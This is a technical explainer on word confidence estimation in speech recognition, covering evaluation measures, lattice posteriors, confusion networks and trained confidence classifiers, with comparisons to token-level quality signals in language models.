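# Word confidence in speech recognition and what it implies for local quality signals in language models

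## What is a word confidence score, and how is it judged?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. A word confidence score is a number that expresses how likely one word of that text is to be correct. Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient takes fifteen milligrams a day" and the recognizer, the program that does the transcribing, outputs "the patient takes fifty milligrams a day". The sentence is good English, so a grammar check will not catch the mistake, and a nurse who never heard the recording has no reason to doubt "fifty". A useful confidence score would be low on "fifty" and high on the other six words, and it would have to be computed without knowing what the doctor said.

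Speech researchers have worked on word confidence since the 1990s. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face a similar problem. An answer of several hundred words may contain one wrong date or one faulty calculation step, and a single grade for the whole answer does not show where the error is. A local quality signal is a score for part of the output, such as a few words or a step of reasoning. Error localization means identifying the part that is wrong.

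### How a recognizer arrives at a word

A recognizer first cuts the recording into short frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the sound. In the design that was standard for decades, it then searches through possible word sequences and gives each one an acoustic score for how well the sounds of its words match the frames, and a language score for how common the sequence is. The recognizer multiplies the two scores and outputs the sequence with the highest product. In the dictation example, both versions are plausible sentences with similar language scores, so a slight difference in how the end of one word sounded determines which version the recognizer outputs.

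That product is P(X|W) × P(W), where X is the sound and W is a word sequence. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the transcript is right, P(W|X), by dividing the product by P(X), the probability of the sound under all possible word sequences taken together. P(X) is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer can skip the division and still find the best one. But the undivided score depends heavily on the length of the recording, the microphone and the background noise, so a perfect transcript of a long sentence can easily score lower than a garbled transcript of a short one. The score also applies to the whole sentence, while the nurse's question is about one word.

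Newer recognizers produce something closer to a probability. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the part that writes the text as essentially a language model with the audio as an additional input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next letter or word piece, given the audio and the text so far. Engineers often then rescore the list of best complete transcripts (the N-best list). They divide each transcript's log probability by its length, because most models assign higher probabilities to shorter sentences, and add the log probability from a separate language model, multiplied by a weight they tune on held-out data. The resulting score is again useful only for comparing candidates. Even the raw probabilities are unreliable as confidence scores. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End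 Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that regularization, the techniques that keep a network from memorizing its training data, can severely affect them.

### Which words were right?

Testing any score requires a verdict on each word. Scoring software reaches it by comparing the output with a reference, a transcript that a person has made by ear. NIST, the US standards institute, distributes a widely used program for this, sclite, which lines the two texts up before counting errors. The usual rule is to find the alignment that needs the fewest changes to get from one text to the other. Jurafsky and Martin work through an utterance from a collection of private telephone calls, which ends like this:

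| Spoken | i | left | the | portable | – | phone | upstairs | last | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | i | love | to | portable | form | of | stores | last | night |
| Label | correct | substituted | substituted | correct | inserted | substituted | substituted | correct | correct |

Earlier in the same utterance, the speaker says "phone" once more, but no word in the output lines up with it, so it counts as a deletion. The utterance has 13 spoken words, and the alignment contains six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion. Ten errors divided by 13 words gives a word error rate of 76.9%.

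Confidence research needs the correctness rate, which is the share of output words that are correct. The recognizer output 15 words here and six were correct, so the correctness rate is 40%, whereas one minus the word error rate would be 23%. Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, warn against confusing the two. They count both substitutions and insertions as wrong words and exclude deletions, since a missing word leaves nothing in the output to score. This omission matters because if a recognizer drops "no" from "no known allergies", the two remaining words are correct and deserve high confidence, even though the meaning is reversed.

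The labels also depend on how the text is standardized before alignment. Scorers commonly remove "um" and "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write out "$100" in words and unify British and American spelling. Without these steps, the alignment marks many acceptable words as wrong, and these false errors count against the confidence score.

Researchers have used aligned transcripts, which supply thousands of words known to be right or wrong, to build and test many kinds of score. Hui Jiang's survey *Confidence Measures for Speech Recognition* (2005) sorts the methods into three families. Predictor-feature methods combine quantities that tend to differ between right and wrong words into one number. Gillick and colleagues, for example, used features including a word's duration and the fraction of the 100 best transcripts that have the same word in the same position. Posterior-probability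 methods compute the share of the recognizer's total probability that goes to transcripts containing the word, usually from a lattice, a graph of the alternatives remaining after the search. Utterance verification treats the word as a hypothesis to test, and compares how well the sound fits a model of that word with how well it fits a competing model that represents anything else.

### What a token probability is

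A language model also produces text by choosing among scored alternatives, but without a recording to match. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token the program drew.

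A token's probability measures how expected the token was. If the model had sampled "your", which had a probability of 0.15, that would not have been an error, because "So long and thanks for your help" is a good sentence. Speech recognition differs mainly in that the doctor said one particular word, so any probability the recognizer puts on "fifteen" counts against "fifty". In free text, the probability on other tokens may belong to other wordings of the same correct answer. A low token probability can therefore mean that the model has no firm basis for a fact, or only that there were many ways to phrase it.

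Labels are also harder to get for language model output. In speech recognition, comparing the output with a human transcript easily shows which words are wrong. An essay or a proof usually has no single reference text to compare against, so a person or a checking program has to mark the errors, and two people may disagree about where an error begins. The comparison is still worthwhile because a modern recognizer works much like a language model, generating text token by token, with the audio as an extra input.

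### What people want the scores for

The oldest use of word confidence scores is to flag errors. Gillick and colleagues expected speech recognition to remain "fraught with error" for the foreseeable future. They hoped to reduce the harm by showing where the mistakes might be, so that a search engine, for example, could rely on the more trustworthy parts of a transcript. Similarly, an editor could check only the doubtful words.

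Confidence scores also help developers choose training data. They send low-scoring recordings to human transcribers, because training on those improves the recognizer most, and add high-scoring automatic transcripts to the training set as if people had written them. Li and colleagues tried this kind of selection on recorded TED talks, using scores for whole utterances. Among the utterances ranked highest by the recognizer's own probabilities, 48.5% still contained at least one error. When a separately trained confidence model ranked the utterances instead, the figure fell to 25.5%.

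Local scores can also serve as rewards when training a language model, so that training raises or lowers the probability of individual parts of an answer according to their scores.

These uses depend on different properties of a score. An editor with time to check fifty words needs the fifty most doubtful ones, whether they score 0.2 or 0.7. What matters here is ranking (or discrimination), which is how well the scores put wrong words below right ones. A program that accepts every word above 0.95, on the expectation that at most one in twenty will be wrong, relies on the values themselves. It therefore needs calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A calibrated system gets 80% of the words with a confidence of 0.8 right.

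### Measures of ranking

The table compares four ways of scoring a ten-word transcript, with eight words right and two wrong, on four common measures. The confidence error rate uses the best available threshold, and the expected calibration error uses ten bins of equal width.

| Scores on the ten words | Confidence error rate | ROC area | Expected calibration error | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right words 0.9, wrong words 0.4 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
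| The same, but one wrong word at 0.999 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.65 |
| Every word 0.8 | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right words 0.51, wrong words 0.50 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.29 | −0.35 |

The simplest of these, the confidence error rate, is the share of words tagged incorrectly when every word scoring above a chosen threshold is tagged as right and every word below it as wrong. The baseline is the error rate from tagging every word as right, which here is 20%. This baseline is very hard to improve on when the recognizer is accurate. If only 3% of the words are wrong, the baseline is 3%, and flagging words as wrong lowers the error rate only when more than half of the flagged words are wrong. A score that doesn't improve on the baseline can still be quite useful to an editor.

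The equal error rate avoids this by using proportions within each group. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of right words that the system rejects equals the share of wrong words that it accepts. But equal shares can be very different numbers of words when one group is much larger than the other. On clean audiobook recordings, Li and colleagues report an equal error rate of 21.6% for the recognizer's own probabilities, with a word error rate of 2.7%. Ignoring deletions, 1,000 words would contain about 27 errors. At the equal-error threshold, the system would flag about 21 of them along with about 210 correct words, or ten false alarms for each error caught.

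Other measures cover all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right words accepted against the share of wrong words accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of accepted words that are right, against recall, the share of right words accepted. Li and colleagues prefer it because it is more informative when the numbers of right and wrong words are very unequal.

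The area under the precision-recall curve depends heavily on whether right or wrong words are the target. With right words as the target, as in their experiments, random scores already reach an area about equal to the share of right words, which is more than 97% on those audiobooks. The recognizer's own probabilities reached 99.29% and a trained confidence model 99.64%, so both methods look nearly perfect and the difference negligible. Their equal error rates, 21.6% and 16.4%, show that both still make many errors and that the gap between them is larger. If wrong words were the target, random scores would be near 3%, which would leave far more room to tell one method from another.

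The ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their values. In the last row of the table, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 separate right words from wrong ones perfectly but would be worthless as probabilities.

### Measures of calibration, and normalized cross-entropy

Expected calibration error measures how closely the confidence values themselves match actual accuracy. Words are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of words in the bin. The third row of the table shows that a perfect result can mean little, because scoring every word 0.8 when 80% of the words are right gives an error of zero without distinguishing any word from the others.

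The second row shows a less obvious weakness. Raising one wrong word's score from 0.4 to 0.999 makes the scores worse, yet the calibration error improves from 0.16 to 0.06. This happens because the near-certain mistake falls in the same bin as eight correct words whose scores were slightly too low, and the two faults cancel. If the mistake had its own bin, the calibration error would rise to 0.22. Narrower bins reduce the problem, and Li and colleagues used 50.

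Normalized cross-entropy (NCE) responds to both ranking and calibration. The idea behind it appears in Gillick and colleagues, who define confidence as the probability that a recognized word is correct and ask how much better a set of confidences predicts the labels than a constant would. Somebody who knows only that 80% of the words are right can do no better than to assign 0.8 to each. The formula is

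NCE = (H(c) − H(c,p)) / H(c)

where c stands for the labels (1 for a right word, 0 for a wrong one) and p for the confidences. H(c) is the uncertainty about the labels when only the overall accuracy is known. H(c,p) is the cross-entropy, which adds up, word by word, minus the logarithm of the probability that the confidences gave to what actually happened. A perfect set of confidences has an NCE of 1. The constant guess gets 0, and anything below 0 is misleading, since the reader would have been better off with the overall accuracy alone.

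Base-2 logarithms give the uncertainty in bits. At 80% accuracy, each word carries 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so H(c) for ten words is 7.22. In the first row of the table, each right word has a confidence of 0.9 and contributes 0.152 bits. Each wrong word has a confidence of 0.4, which leaves a probability of 0.6 that it is wrong, and contributes 0.737 bits. The eight right words and two wrong words contribute 2.69 bits in total. NCE is therefore (7.22 − 2.69) / 7.22, or about 0.63, which means the confidences have removed 63% of the uncertainty.

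If the score of one wrong word rises to 0.999 and the other nine scores stay the same, the new score leaves a probability of only 0.001 that the word is wrong. That word then contributes 9.97 bits to H(c,p), more than the initial uncertainty about the whole transcript. H(c,p) rises to 11.92, and NCE falls to about −0.65.

Frank Wessel and colleagues objected to this behavior in *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2001). If a wrong word has a confidence of exactly 1, its contribution is infinite, and NCE falls to minus infinity however good the other scores are. NIST's sclite avoids this by replacing a confidence of 1.0 with 0.9999999 and one of 0.0 with 0.0000001. A fully confident error then contributes about 23 bits, a penalty that depends on the arbitrary number of decimal places. In the ten-word example, that would still bring NCE down to −2.5, but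 in a test of 10,000 words with the same accuracy, one such error lowers it by only 0.003. So the objection matters most for small test sets and for systems that often give wrong words full confidence.

Whether such a steep penalty is a defect depends on how the scores are used. For an editor working through a list of doubtful words, a missed error counts the same whatever its score. In the doctor's dictation, a wrong "fifty" marked as almost certainly right is the most dangerous output the system could produce, so a steep penalty is appropriate.

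Early NCE values on real speech were modest. Gillick and colleagues report the geometric mean of the probabilities that their confidences gave to the true labels. It was 0.587 on telephone conversations between strangers, against 0.526 for the constant guess, and 0.769 on newspaper text read aloud, against 0.688. These figures correspond to NCE values of about 0.17 and 0.30. The read speech was also much easier to recognize, with 88% of the words correct against 66% for the conversations, and Gillick and colleagues concede that their method cannot easily separate the quality of the confidences from the error rate of the recognizer. Dividing by H(c) only partly corrects for this, so NCE figures from different recognizers or different recordings are not strictly comparable. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, instead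 proposed a joint measure of recognition and confidence performance.

Which of two methods is better can also depend on the measure. Li and colleagues compared the recognizer's own probabilities with their trained confidence model on TED talks, using a recognizer trained on audiobooks. The confidence model raised the precision-recall area from 96.5% to 98.8%, and lowered the equal error rate from 24.1% to 18.3% and the expected calibration error from 6.2% to 3.4%. But NCE got worse, falling from 0.17 to 0.12. A modest number of wrong words with confidence close to 1 would be enough to produce this pattern, because they would lower NCE but hardly affect the ranking or the bin averages in a test of many thousands of words. The trained model is clearly the better tool for an editor looking for errors in those talks, but the lower NCE is a reason to hesitate before using it in a program that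 treats each score as a literal probability.

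## How does a word lattice give each word a probability?

Dividing a recognizer's raw score for a transcript by P(X) would turn the score into a probability, but P(X) is a sum over all possible word sequences, and there are too many to add up. A recognizer discards almost all of these sequences during its search, and in the 1990s speech researchers began summing the scores of those that remained. Each word's probability, called the word posterior, is the share of this total that comes from transcripts containing that word at the same place.

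### A graph of the alternatives

A word lattice, or word graph, stores the remaining transcripts as a network. Its nodes are points in time, and each link between two nodes carries one word with its acoustic and language scores. Each path from the first node to the last gives one candidate transcript, whose score is the product of the scores on its links. Transcripts that agree for part of their length can share links, so a lattice can hold far more of them than a list could. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, counted about 10^81 paths in the lattices for 2,427 telephone utterances averaging about eight words each.

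Suppose the search has left three candidates for a short utterance: "the cat sat", "a cat sad" and "a hat sat". The table lists the links of this lattice. Each link score is the acoustic score times the language score. The example uses round numbers instead of the tiny ones that real recognizers produce.

| Link | Forward score | Link score | Backward score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
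| a | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| cat (after "the") | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cat (after "a") | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| hat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| sat (after "the cat") | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| sad | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| sat (after "a hat") | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

Multiplying along the paths gives 0.04 for "the cat sat" and 0.03 for each of the other two. The total is 0.10, so the three transcripts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

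### Adding up the paths

A word's posterior is the sum of the probabilities of the transcripts that contain it. Adding these up directly is easy with three paths but impossible with 10^81, so researchers use the forward-backward algorithm, which goes through the lattice twice. Kemp and Schaaf (1997), in *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices*, borrowed it from acoustic model training, where it was already standard.

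The first pass runs from left to right and gives each node j a forward score α(j), the summed score of all partial paths that lead to it. The second pass runs from right to left and gives each node i a backward score β(i), the summed score of all partial paths from there to the end. If w(e) is the score of a link e from node i to node j, then

α(j) = Σ α(i) × w(e), summed over all links that enter j

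β(i) = Σ w(e) × β(j), summed over all links that leave i

with α(start) = 1 and β(end) = 1. Every path through the link consists of a way to reach it, the link itself and a way to finish, so the posterior of the link is

p(e|X) = α(i) × w(e) × β(j) / α(end)

For "a" in the table, the forward score at the start is 1 and the link score is 0.3. Two partial paths follow, "cat sad" with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and "hat sat" with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the backward score is their sum, 0.2. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.06, and dividing by the total of 0.10 gives "a" a probability of 0.6.

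The denominator α(end) is the sum over all complete paths and approximates P(X). The backward pass must produce the same total, β(start), so comparing the two is an easy way to check the code. The posteriors of all links that cross a given instant also add up to 1, because every path crosses each instant exactly once. Each pass processes every link once, so the computation grows with the number of links rather than the number of paths.

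### The best sentence and the best words

"The cat sat" is the most probable transcript, so a standard recognizer would output it. But "the" has a posterior of only 0.4, while "a" has 0.6. "Cat" has a posterior of 0.7, from two links, and "sat" also has 0.7. The expected number of correct words in "the cat sat" is the sum of its words' posteriors, 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.8, which leaves 1.2 expected errors. Picking the most probable word at each position gives "a cat sat", with 2.0 expected correct words and 1.0 expected errors.

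The lattice contains no path for "a cat sat", so it gives this transcript zero probability of being entirely right. The transcript is still the better choice if the goal is to get fewer words wrong, but not if the whole sentence has to be right.

Real recognizer output has the same pattern. In an example from Mangu and colleagues, the speaker said "I'm doing fine", but the most probable transcript, at 0.16, was "I do inside", which has every word wrong. Six of the ten best transcripts began with "by doing", so "by" had a posterior of 0.45 and "doing" had 0.49. The most probable third word was "fine", at 0.28. Together these words make "by doing fine", which has only one error, although its probability as a sentence was 0.11.

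Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) had already built a method on this idea in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*. For each transcript on the N-best list, the method counts the word errors against every other transcript, weights each count by that other transcript's probability, and adds up the results. It then outputs the transcript with the lowest total.

### Scaling down the acoustic scores

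Posteriors computed directly from a recognizer's scores are far too extreme. In the standard design, a word's acoustic score is the product of its frames' scores, which treats each frame as independent evidence even though neighboring frames sound nearly alike. A vowel that lasts a tenth of a second fills about ten frames, and if the odds from each frame are 4 to 3 for one vowel over another, the product is about 18 to 1.

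Raising the three path weights in the example to the tenth power increases the share of "the cat sat" to 0.4^10 / (0.4^10 + 2 × 0.3^10), or about 0.90. The posterior of "the" therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.90, and those of "cat" and "sat" rise to about 0.95. A moderately doubtful transcript now looks almost certain. Choosing the best word at each place also stops helping, since one path holds nearly all the probability.

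Recognizers had long compensated for the inflated acoustic scores by multiplying the logarithm of the language score by a tuned weight, λ. That is enough for finding the best transcript, because only the balance between the two scores affects the order. In a sum over paths the overall size of the log scores matters as well. Mangu and colleagues therefore left the language score alone and divided the log acoustic score by λ. Apart from a term for words with several pronunciations, their formula is

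log P(W|X) = log P(W) + (1/λ) × log P(X|W) − C

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities of all the transcripts add up to 1. In their telephone recognizer λ was 12. When they tuned the scale on separate recordings, this setting came out best, which supports the explanation that acoustic models count correlated frames too many times. Frank Wessel and colleagues (2001) scaled the acoustic scores down even further, multiplying their logarithms by 0.05 or 0.06.

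Dividing log scores by a constant is what language model developers call raising the temperature. In both fields, it preserves the order of complete alternatives if it is applied to their whole scores. But it can change how words rank by posterior, because a word's posterior is a sum over many alternatives. At the original scale, "a" has a posterior of 0.6 and "the" has 0.4. Raising each alternative's probability to the tenth power and renormalizing changes these to 0.10 and 0.90.

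### Adding up copies of the same word

The second correction accounts for uncertain word boundaries. A recognizer can rarely determine exactly where one word ends and the next begins, so a lattice often contains several copies of the same word with boundaries a few frames apart. If three copies of "fifty" have posteriors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, each looks doubtful, but together they give a probability of 0.75 that the word was spoken there.

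Wessel and colleagues tested several ways of combining the probabilities of a word's copies. The simplest adds the probabilities of all links that carry the same word as the chosen link and overlap with it in time. This clearly improved the scores on all five of their test collections, but the sum can exceed 1. In "very very good", for example, the first "very" on one path may overlap with the second "very" on another, and the rule counts both. A stricter version counts only the copies that cross the middle frame of the chosen word. Since the probabilities of all links crossing one frame add up to 1, this sum cannot exceed 1.

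### Confusion networks

Adding up a word's copies gives its posterior but does not identify the words that compete with it. In a lattice, alternatives start and end at different times, and two short words may compete with one long one. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke solved this by forcing the lattice into a single sequence of positions, each with its own set of competing words. They first described the method in 1999, in *Finding Consensus Among Words*, and named the result a confusion network.

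The construction begins with the link posteriors from the forward-backward algorithm. The program must discard links with very low posteriors, below 0.001 in the telephone experiments, because two words can share a place only if neither comes before the other on any path. "Be" and "me" sound alike and may occupy the same moment, but a single improbable path containing "be me" would prevent them from sharing a place.

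The program then merges links in two rounds. In the first, it joins links with the same word, starting with pairs that overlap most in time and have the highest posteriors. In the second, it joins groups of different words, favoring words that sound similar and are probable, until all the groups are in one definite order. A word's posterior in each group is the sum of the posteriors of its links in that group.

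Some paths may have no word at a given place. Their share of the probability goes to an "empty" word, which competes with the others. The network can therefore give a probability to an omission, which an ordinary confidence score cannot do. If the empty word gets 0.55 and "no" gets 0.45 at the start of "no known allergies", the transcript will omit "no", but an editor can still see from the network that the decision was close.

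Mangu and colleagues call the sequence of most probable entries, one from each place, the consensus hypothesis. On the telephone conversations it lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3% but raised the share of sentences containing an error from 65.3% to 65.8%, the same trade-off as in the three-path example. On radio and television news the word error rate fell from 33.1% to 32.5%, with a larger gain on utterances of more than 25 words than on shorter ones.

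The merging step is greedy, meaning the program never undoes a merge, so it needs the posteriors to get the early merges right. When Mangu and colleagues left them out of the similarity measure, the number of wrongly deleted words rose from 1,837 to 2,165. Leaving out the comparison of sounds made no difference as long as the lattice had word times. They also checked whether forcing everything into one row distorts the error counts, and found that for pairs of transcripts drawn from the lattices, the error count per utterance differed from the usual one by only 0.15 on average.

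In the networks, the top candidate for a word was more likely to be correct when it had fewer surviving competitors. A quarter of the places on the telephone test had a single candidate, which was correct 97% of the time. Another quarter had two candidates, and the more probable one was correct 90% of the time. Where the two best candidates had similar posteriors, choosing the higher one was almost no better than choosing between them at random. Such a near tie is useful to an editor because the second candidate is about as likely as the first to be the right correction.

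### How well posteriors find wrong words

Kemp and Schaaf tested lattice scores on spontaneous German conversations in which two people arrange a meeting. The test recordings contained 5,940 words. Of the words the recognizer output, 85.3% were correct, so tagging every word as correct gave a confidence error rate of 14.7%. A classifier that used only the link posterior made 18.3% fewer tagging errors than this baseline, and one that used eleven features from outside the lattice, including word length and speaking rate, made 13.6% fewer.

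Kemp and Schaaf also tried two rougher measures of competition. Hypothesis density is the number of links that cross the same stretch of time as a word. Acoustic stability is the share of about 100 alternative transcripts that keep the word when the recognizer changes the balance between acoustic and language scores. Hypothesis density reduced tagging errors by 14.9%, and acoustic stability reduced them by 14.3%. A classifier that used all the features reduced them by roughly 30%.

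In *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, Wessel, Macherey and Ney (1999) found that posteriors were clearly better than either density or stability on English, German and Dutch recordings. In a larger study of five collections, published by Wessel and colleagues in 2001, posteriors lowered the confidence error rate by 19% to 35% compared with tagging every word as correct. In a 100-word transcript with 20 wrong words, that means 13 to 16 mistaken tags instead of 20.

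In the 2001 study, combining the posterior with other measures brought no further gain, which seems to contradict Kemp and Schaaf's result. The difference is probably that Kemp and Schaaf used the probability of a single link, without adding the probabilities of links for the same word at slightly different times. Their density and stability features may have recovered some of the information this lost. A posterior already captures the information in the recognizer's own scores, so another feature computed from those scores is unlikely to add much. The 2001 result does not show that a posterior contains everything worth knowing about a word.

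### Posteriors from N-best lists

A simpler way to get a word's posterior is to turn the scores of the transcripts in the N-best list into probabilities that sum to 1, then add the probabilities of the transcripts that have the word at the same place. Wessel and colleagues got weaker results with this method on spontaneous speech and broadcasts.

An utterance with ten places where two words are possible has 1,024 possible transcripts, and a list of 300 leaves out most of them. The transcripts at the top of the list tend to differ in only a few places, so a doubtful word elsewhere may be the same in all 300 and get a posterior of 1. Longer utterances make this worse, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

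The word error rates that Mangu and colleagues measured fit this explanation. On telephone utterances, which averaged eight words, choosing from a list of 300 transcripts reduced errors half as much as the lattice method did. On broadcast utterances, which averaged 17 words, the list brought almost no improvement. They also tested a version that computed posteriors from the lattice but could output only transcripts on the list. Its error rate on the telephone test was halfway between those of the two methods, so about half of the lattice's advantage over the list came from better posteriors and the rest from having more transcripts to choose from.

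In one experiment on Mandarin, lattices did no better than N-best lists at tagging words as correct or incorrect. *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (Lv, Wang and Lu, 2002) reports a confidence error rate of 18.82% with word graphs and 18.43% with N-best lists. An acoustic score alone gave 33.44%, and tagging every word as correct gave 49.62%. Both word graphs and N-best lists reduced that baseline error by more than 60%, compared with 19% to 35% for Wessel and colleagues, but the baseline was easy to beat because about half the words in this test were wrong.

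### When the right word is missing

A lattice can divide probability only among the alternatives it contains. If the recognizer in the example had pruned "a hat sat" during its search, the two remaining transcripts would have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. The posterior of "the" would rise from 0.4 to 0.57, and that of "cat" from 0.7 to 1, with no change in the recording. The recognizer would then assign full confidence to "cat" even if the speaker had said "hat".

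This is why posteriors tend to overestimate how many words are right, as Mangu and colleagues note. In *Large Vocabulary Decoding and Confidence Estimation Using Word Posterior Probabilities* (2000), Gunnar Evermann and Phil Woodland used decision trees to correct the values.

A decision tree trained on words known to be right or wrong learns how often words in each range of posteriors are correct, and replaces the posterior with that figure. This makes the scores usable as probabilities, but it does not restore the alternatives that the search discarded. If 97% of the words without a competitor are right, the tree gives all of them about 0.97, including the 3% that are wrong, so an editor can't pick out the errors by score.

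Larger lattices address the cause. Fabian, Lieb and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of word graph density on the quality of posterior probability based confidence measures*, tested two confidence measures on two collections of spontaneous German speech. Denser lattices significantly improved both, and the confidence error rate fell by up to 41.4% compared with tagging every word as correct. Wessel and colleagues had found that pruning did little harm, so the effect seems to depend on the recognizer and on the lattices' initial size.

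The timing of the pruning also matters. Mangu and colleagues computed the posteriors on the complete lattice, then removed about 95% of the links before building their confusion networks. They kept the full improvement in word error rate, and the discarded links had already counted in the total. A recognizer that prunes during its search leaves the discarded alternatives out of that total.

Even very large lattices omit some of the words that were spoken. Those of Mangu and colleagues had an average of 1,350 links per spoken word, but the path closest to the correct transcript still had a word error rate of 9.5%. In the "I'm doing fine" example, none of the ten best transcripts contains "I'm", so no calculation on that list could have given the word any probability.

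### Lattices and newer recognizers

Many newer recognizers do not produce a word lattice as a by-product of their search, because the probability they give the next word piece depends on the entire text so far. "The cat" and "a cat" therefore lead to different predictions for everything that follows, and their continuations cannot share links. The lattice becomes a tree, and the search keeps only a few of its branches.

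Some designs, such as recognizers with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), avoid this problem. A CTC network gives every possible label a probability at each frame without conditioning on the labels already chosen. *Building Tailored Speech Recognizers for Japanese Speaking Assessment* (2025) arranges these probabilities as a confusion network with one place per frame, then removes repeated labels and blanks to obtain a lattice.

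*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) runs a similar calculation on a different kind of lattice, made of alignments, where every path spells the same transcript and the paths differ only in when each token appears. The calculation treats the transcript as final, so its posteriors describe the timing of a token and do not compare it with rival words.

The probabilities that a text-generating recognizer supplies differ from word posteriors, as a lattice can show. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) uses lattices to compute the probability of the next word given the recording and the words before it, the counterpart of a token probability in a language model. For "a cat sad" in the three-path example, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1. "Sad" gets 1 because no other word follows "a cat" in the lattice. Its posterior is 0.3, because the other two paths,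 with 0.7 of the probability, end in "sat".

A next-word probability takes the earlier words as given, so it can be high for a word that makes sense only after a mistake. It also cannot change when later words fit badly. The posterior avoids both problems because it sums over all the paths, including those that begin differently, and the backward pass brings in the rest of the utterance. A trained confidence model can recover some of this information. The one in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) receives the summed scores of the words before and after each word, along with the word's own score, its rank among the alternatives and its number of tokens.

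## What do trained confidence models add?

A word posterior comes from the recognizer's own scores, so it shares their faults, such as full confidence in a word when the search has discarded its rivals. A trained confidence model is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the recognizer, that learns from the recognizer's past mistakes. Its developers start with aligned transcripts, record measurements of each word, called features, and train the classifier to predict from those features whether the word is right. On new speech, the classifier needs only the features.

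### Features and classifiers

Gillick and colleagues used five features. The first three were the word's duration, its language score, and the share of the 100 best transcripts that contained it. The fourth was the difference between the word's acoustic score and the best score that any part of the acoustic model could reach on the same frames. A difference near zero means that no other sound fits much better. The fifth was the average number of search states still active during the word, which is high when many alternatives remained in the search.

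Their classifier is a generalized linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In its most familiar form, logistic regression, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

where p is the confidence, the x's are the features, and fitting sets the constant a and the weights b. On English telephone conversations, the weight for the share of the 100 best transcripts was 2.7. If that share rises from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes, the left side rises by 1.35, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. A word with a confidence of 0.60 moves up to 0.85.

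This feature was the most informative of the five on three of the four test collections. On the fourth, Spanish telephone calls, the acoustic comparison was the most informative. Within each collection, a speaker's average confidence correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of that speaker's words that were right. Some feature weights differed between collections. Longer words were more likely to be right in English but less likely in Mandarin, which Gillick and colleagues found puzzling.

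A linear model gives each feature the same effect regardless of the others, while a neural network can learn how features interact. For example, it can learn that a good acoustic match is weaker evidence for a word of two sounds than for a word of ten. Weintraub and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on about 20,500 words of telephone conversation, using 13 features. One feature records whether the language model backed off. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, but backs off to using one or none if the combination never appeared in its training data, so backing off indicates an unusual phrase.

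Nearly half the words in the test were wrong, so tagging every word as correct gave a confidence error rate of 48.9%. The network lowered it to 27.7%. For each of five features, the table shows the error rate with that feature alone and with a network trained on the other twelve.

| Feature | Alone | Network without it |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from the N-best list | 31.4% | 29.6% |
| Acoustic score, averaged over speech sounds | 34.7% | 27.9% |
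| Number of speech sounds in the word | 45.8% | 28.2% |
| Trigram probability | 46.2% | 28.2% |
| Back-off level of the language model | 46.9% | 28.0% |

The posterior alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement, and it is the only feature whose removal clearly hurts. Leaving out any other feature adds at most about 11 mistakes in the 2,400 test words. Word length is not very informative by itself, but it helps slightly because no other feature contains the same information.

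### What is left to learn after the posterior

Later work with stronger networks found the same imbalance. *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation* (Li, Ness and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent network that reads the transcript in both directions, so neighboring words can affect each word's score. On Georgian telephone conversations, raw posteriors from a confusion network had an NCE of −0.20 and a precision-recall area of 0.908. A decision tree that only adjusted these values raised NCE to 0.28 but left the area unchanged, since it didn't change how the words ranked by confidence. The recurrent network reached an NCE of 0.29 and an area of 0.920. Most of the gain from training was therefore in calibration, and the decision tree alone achieved nearly all of that gain.

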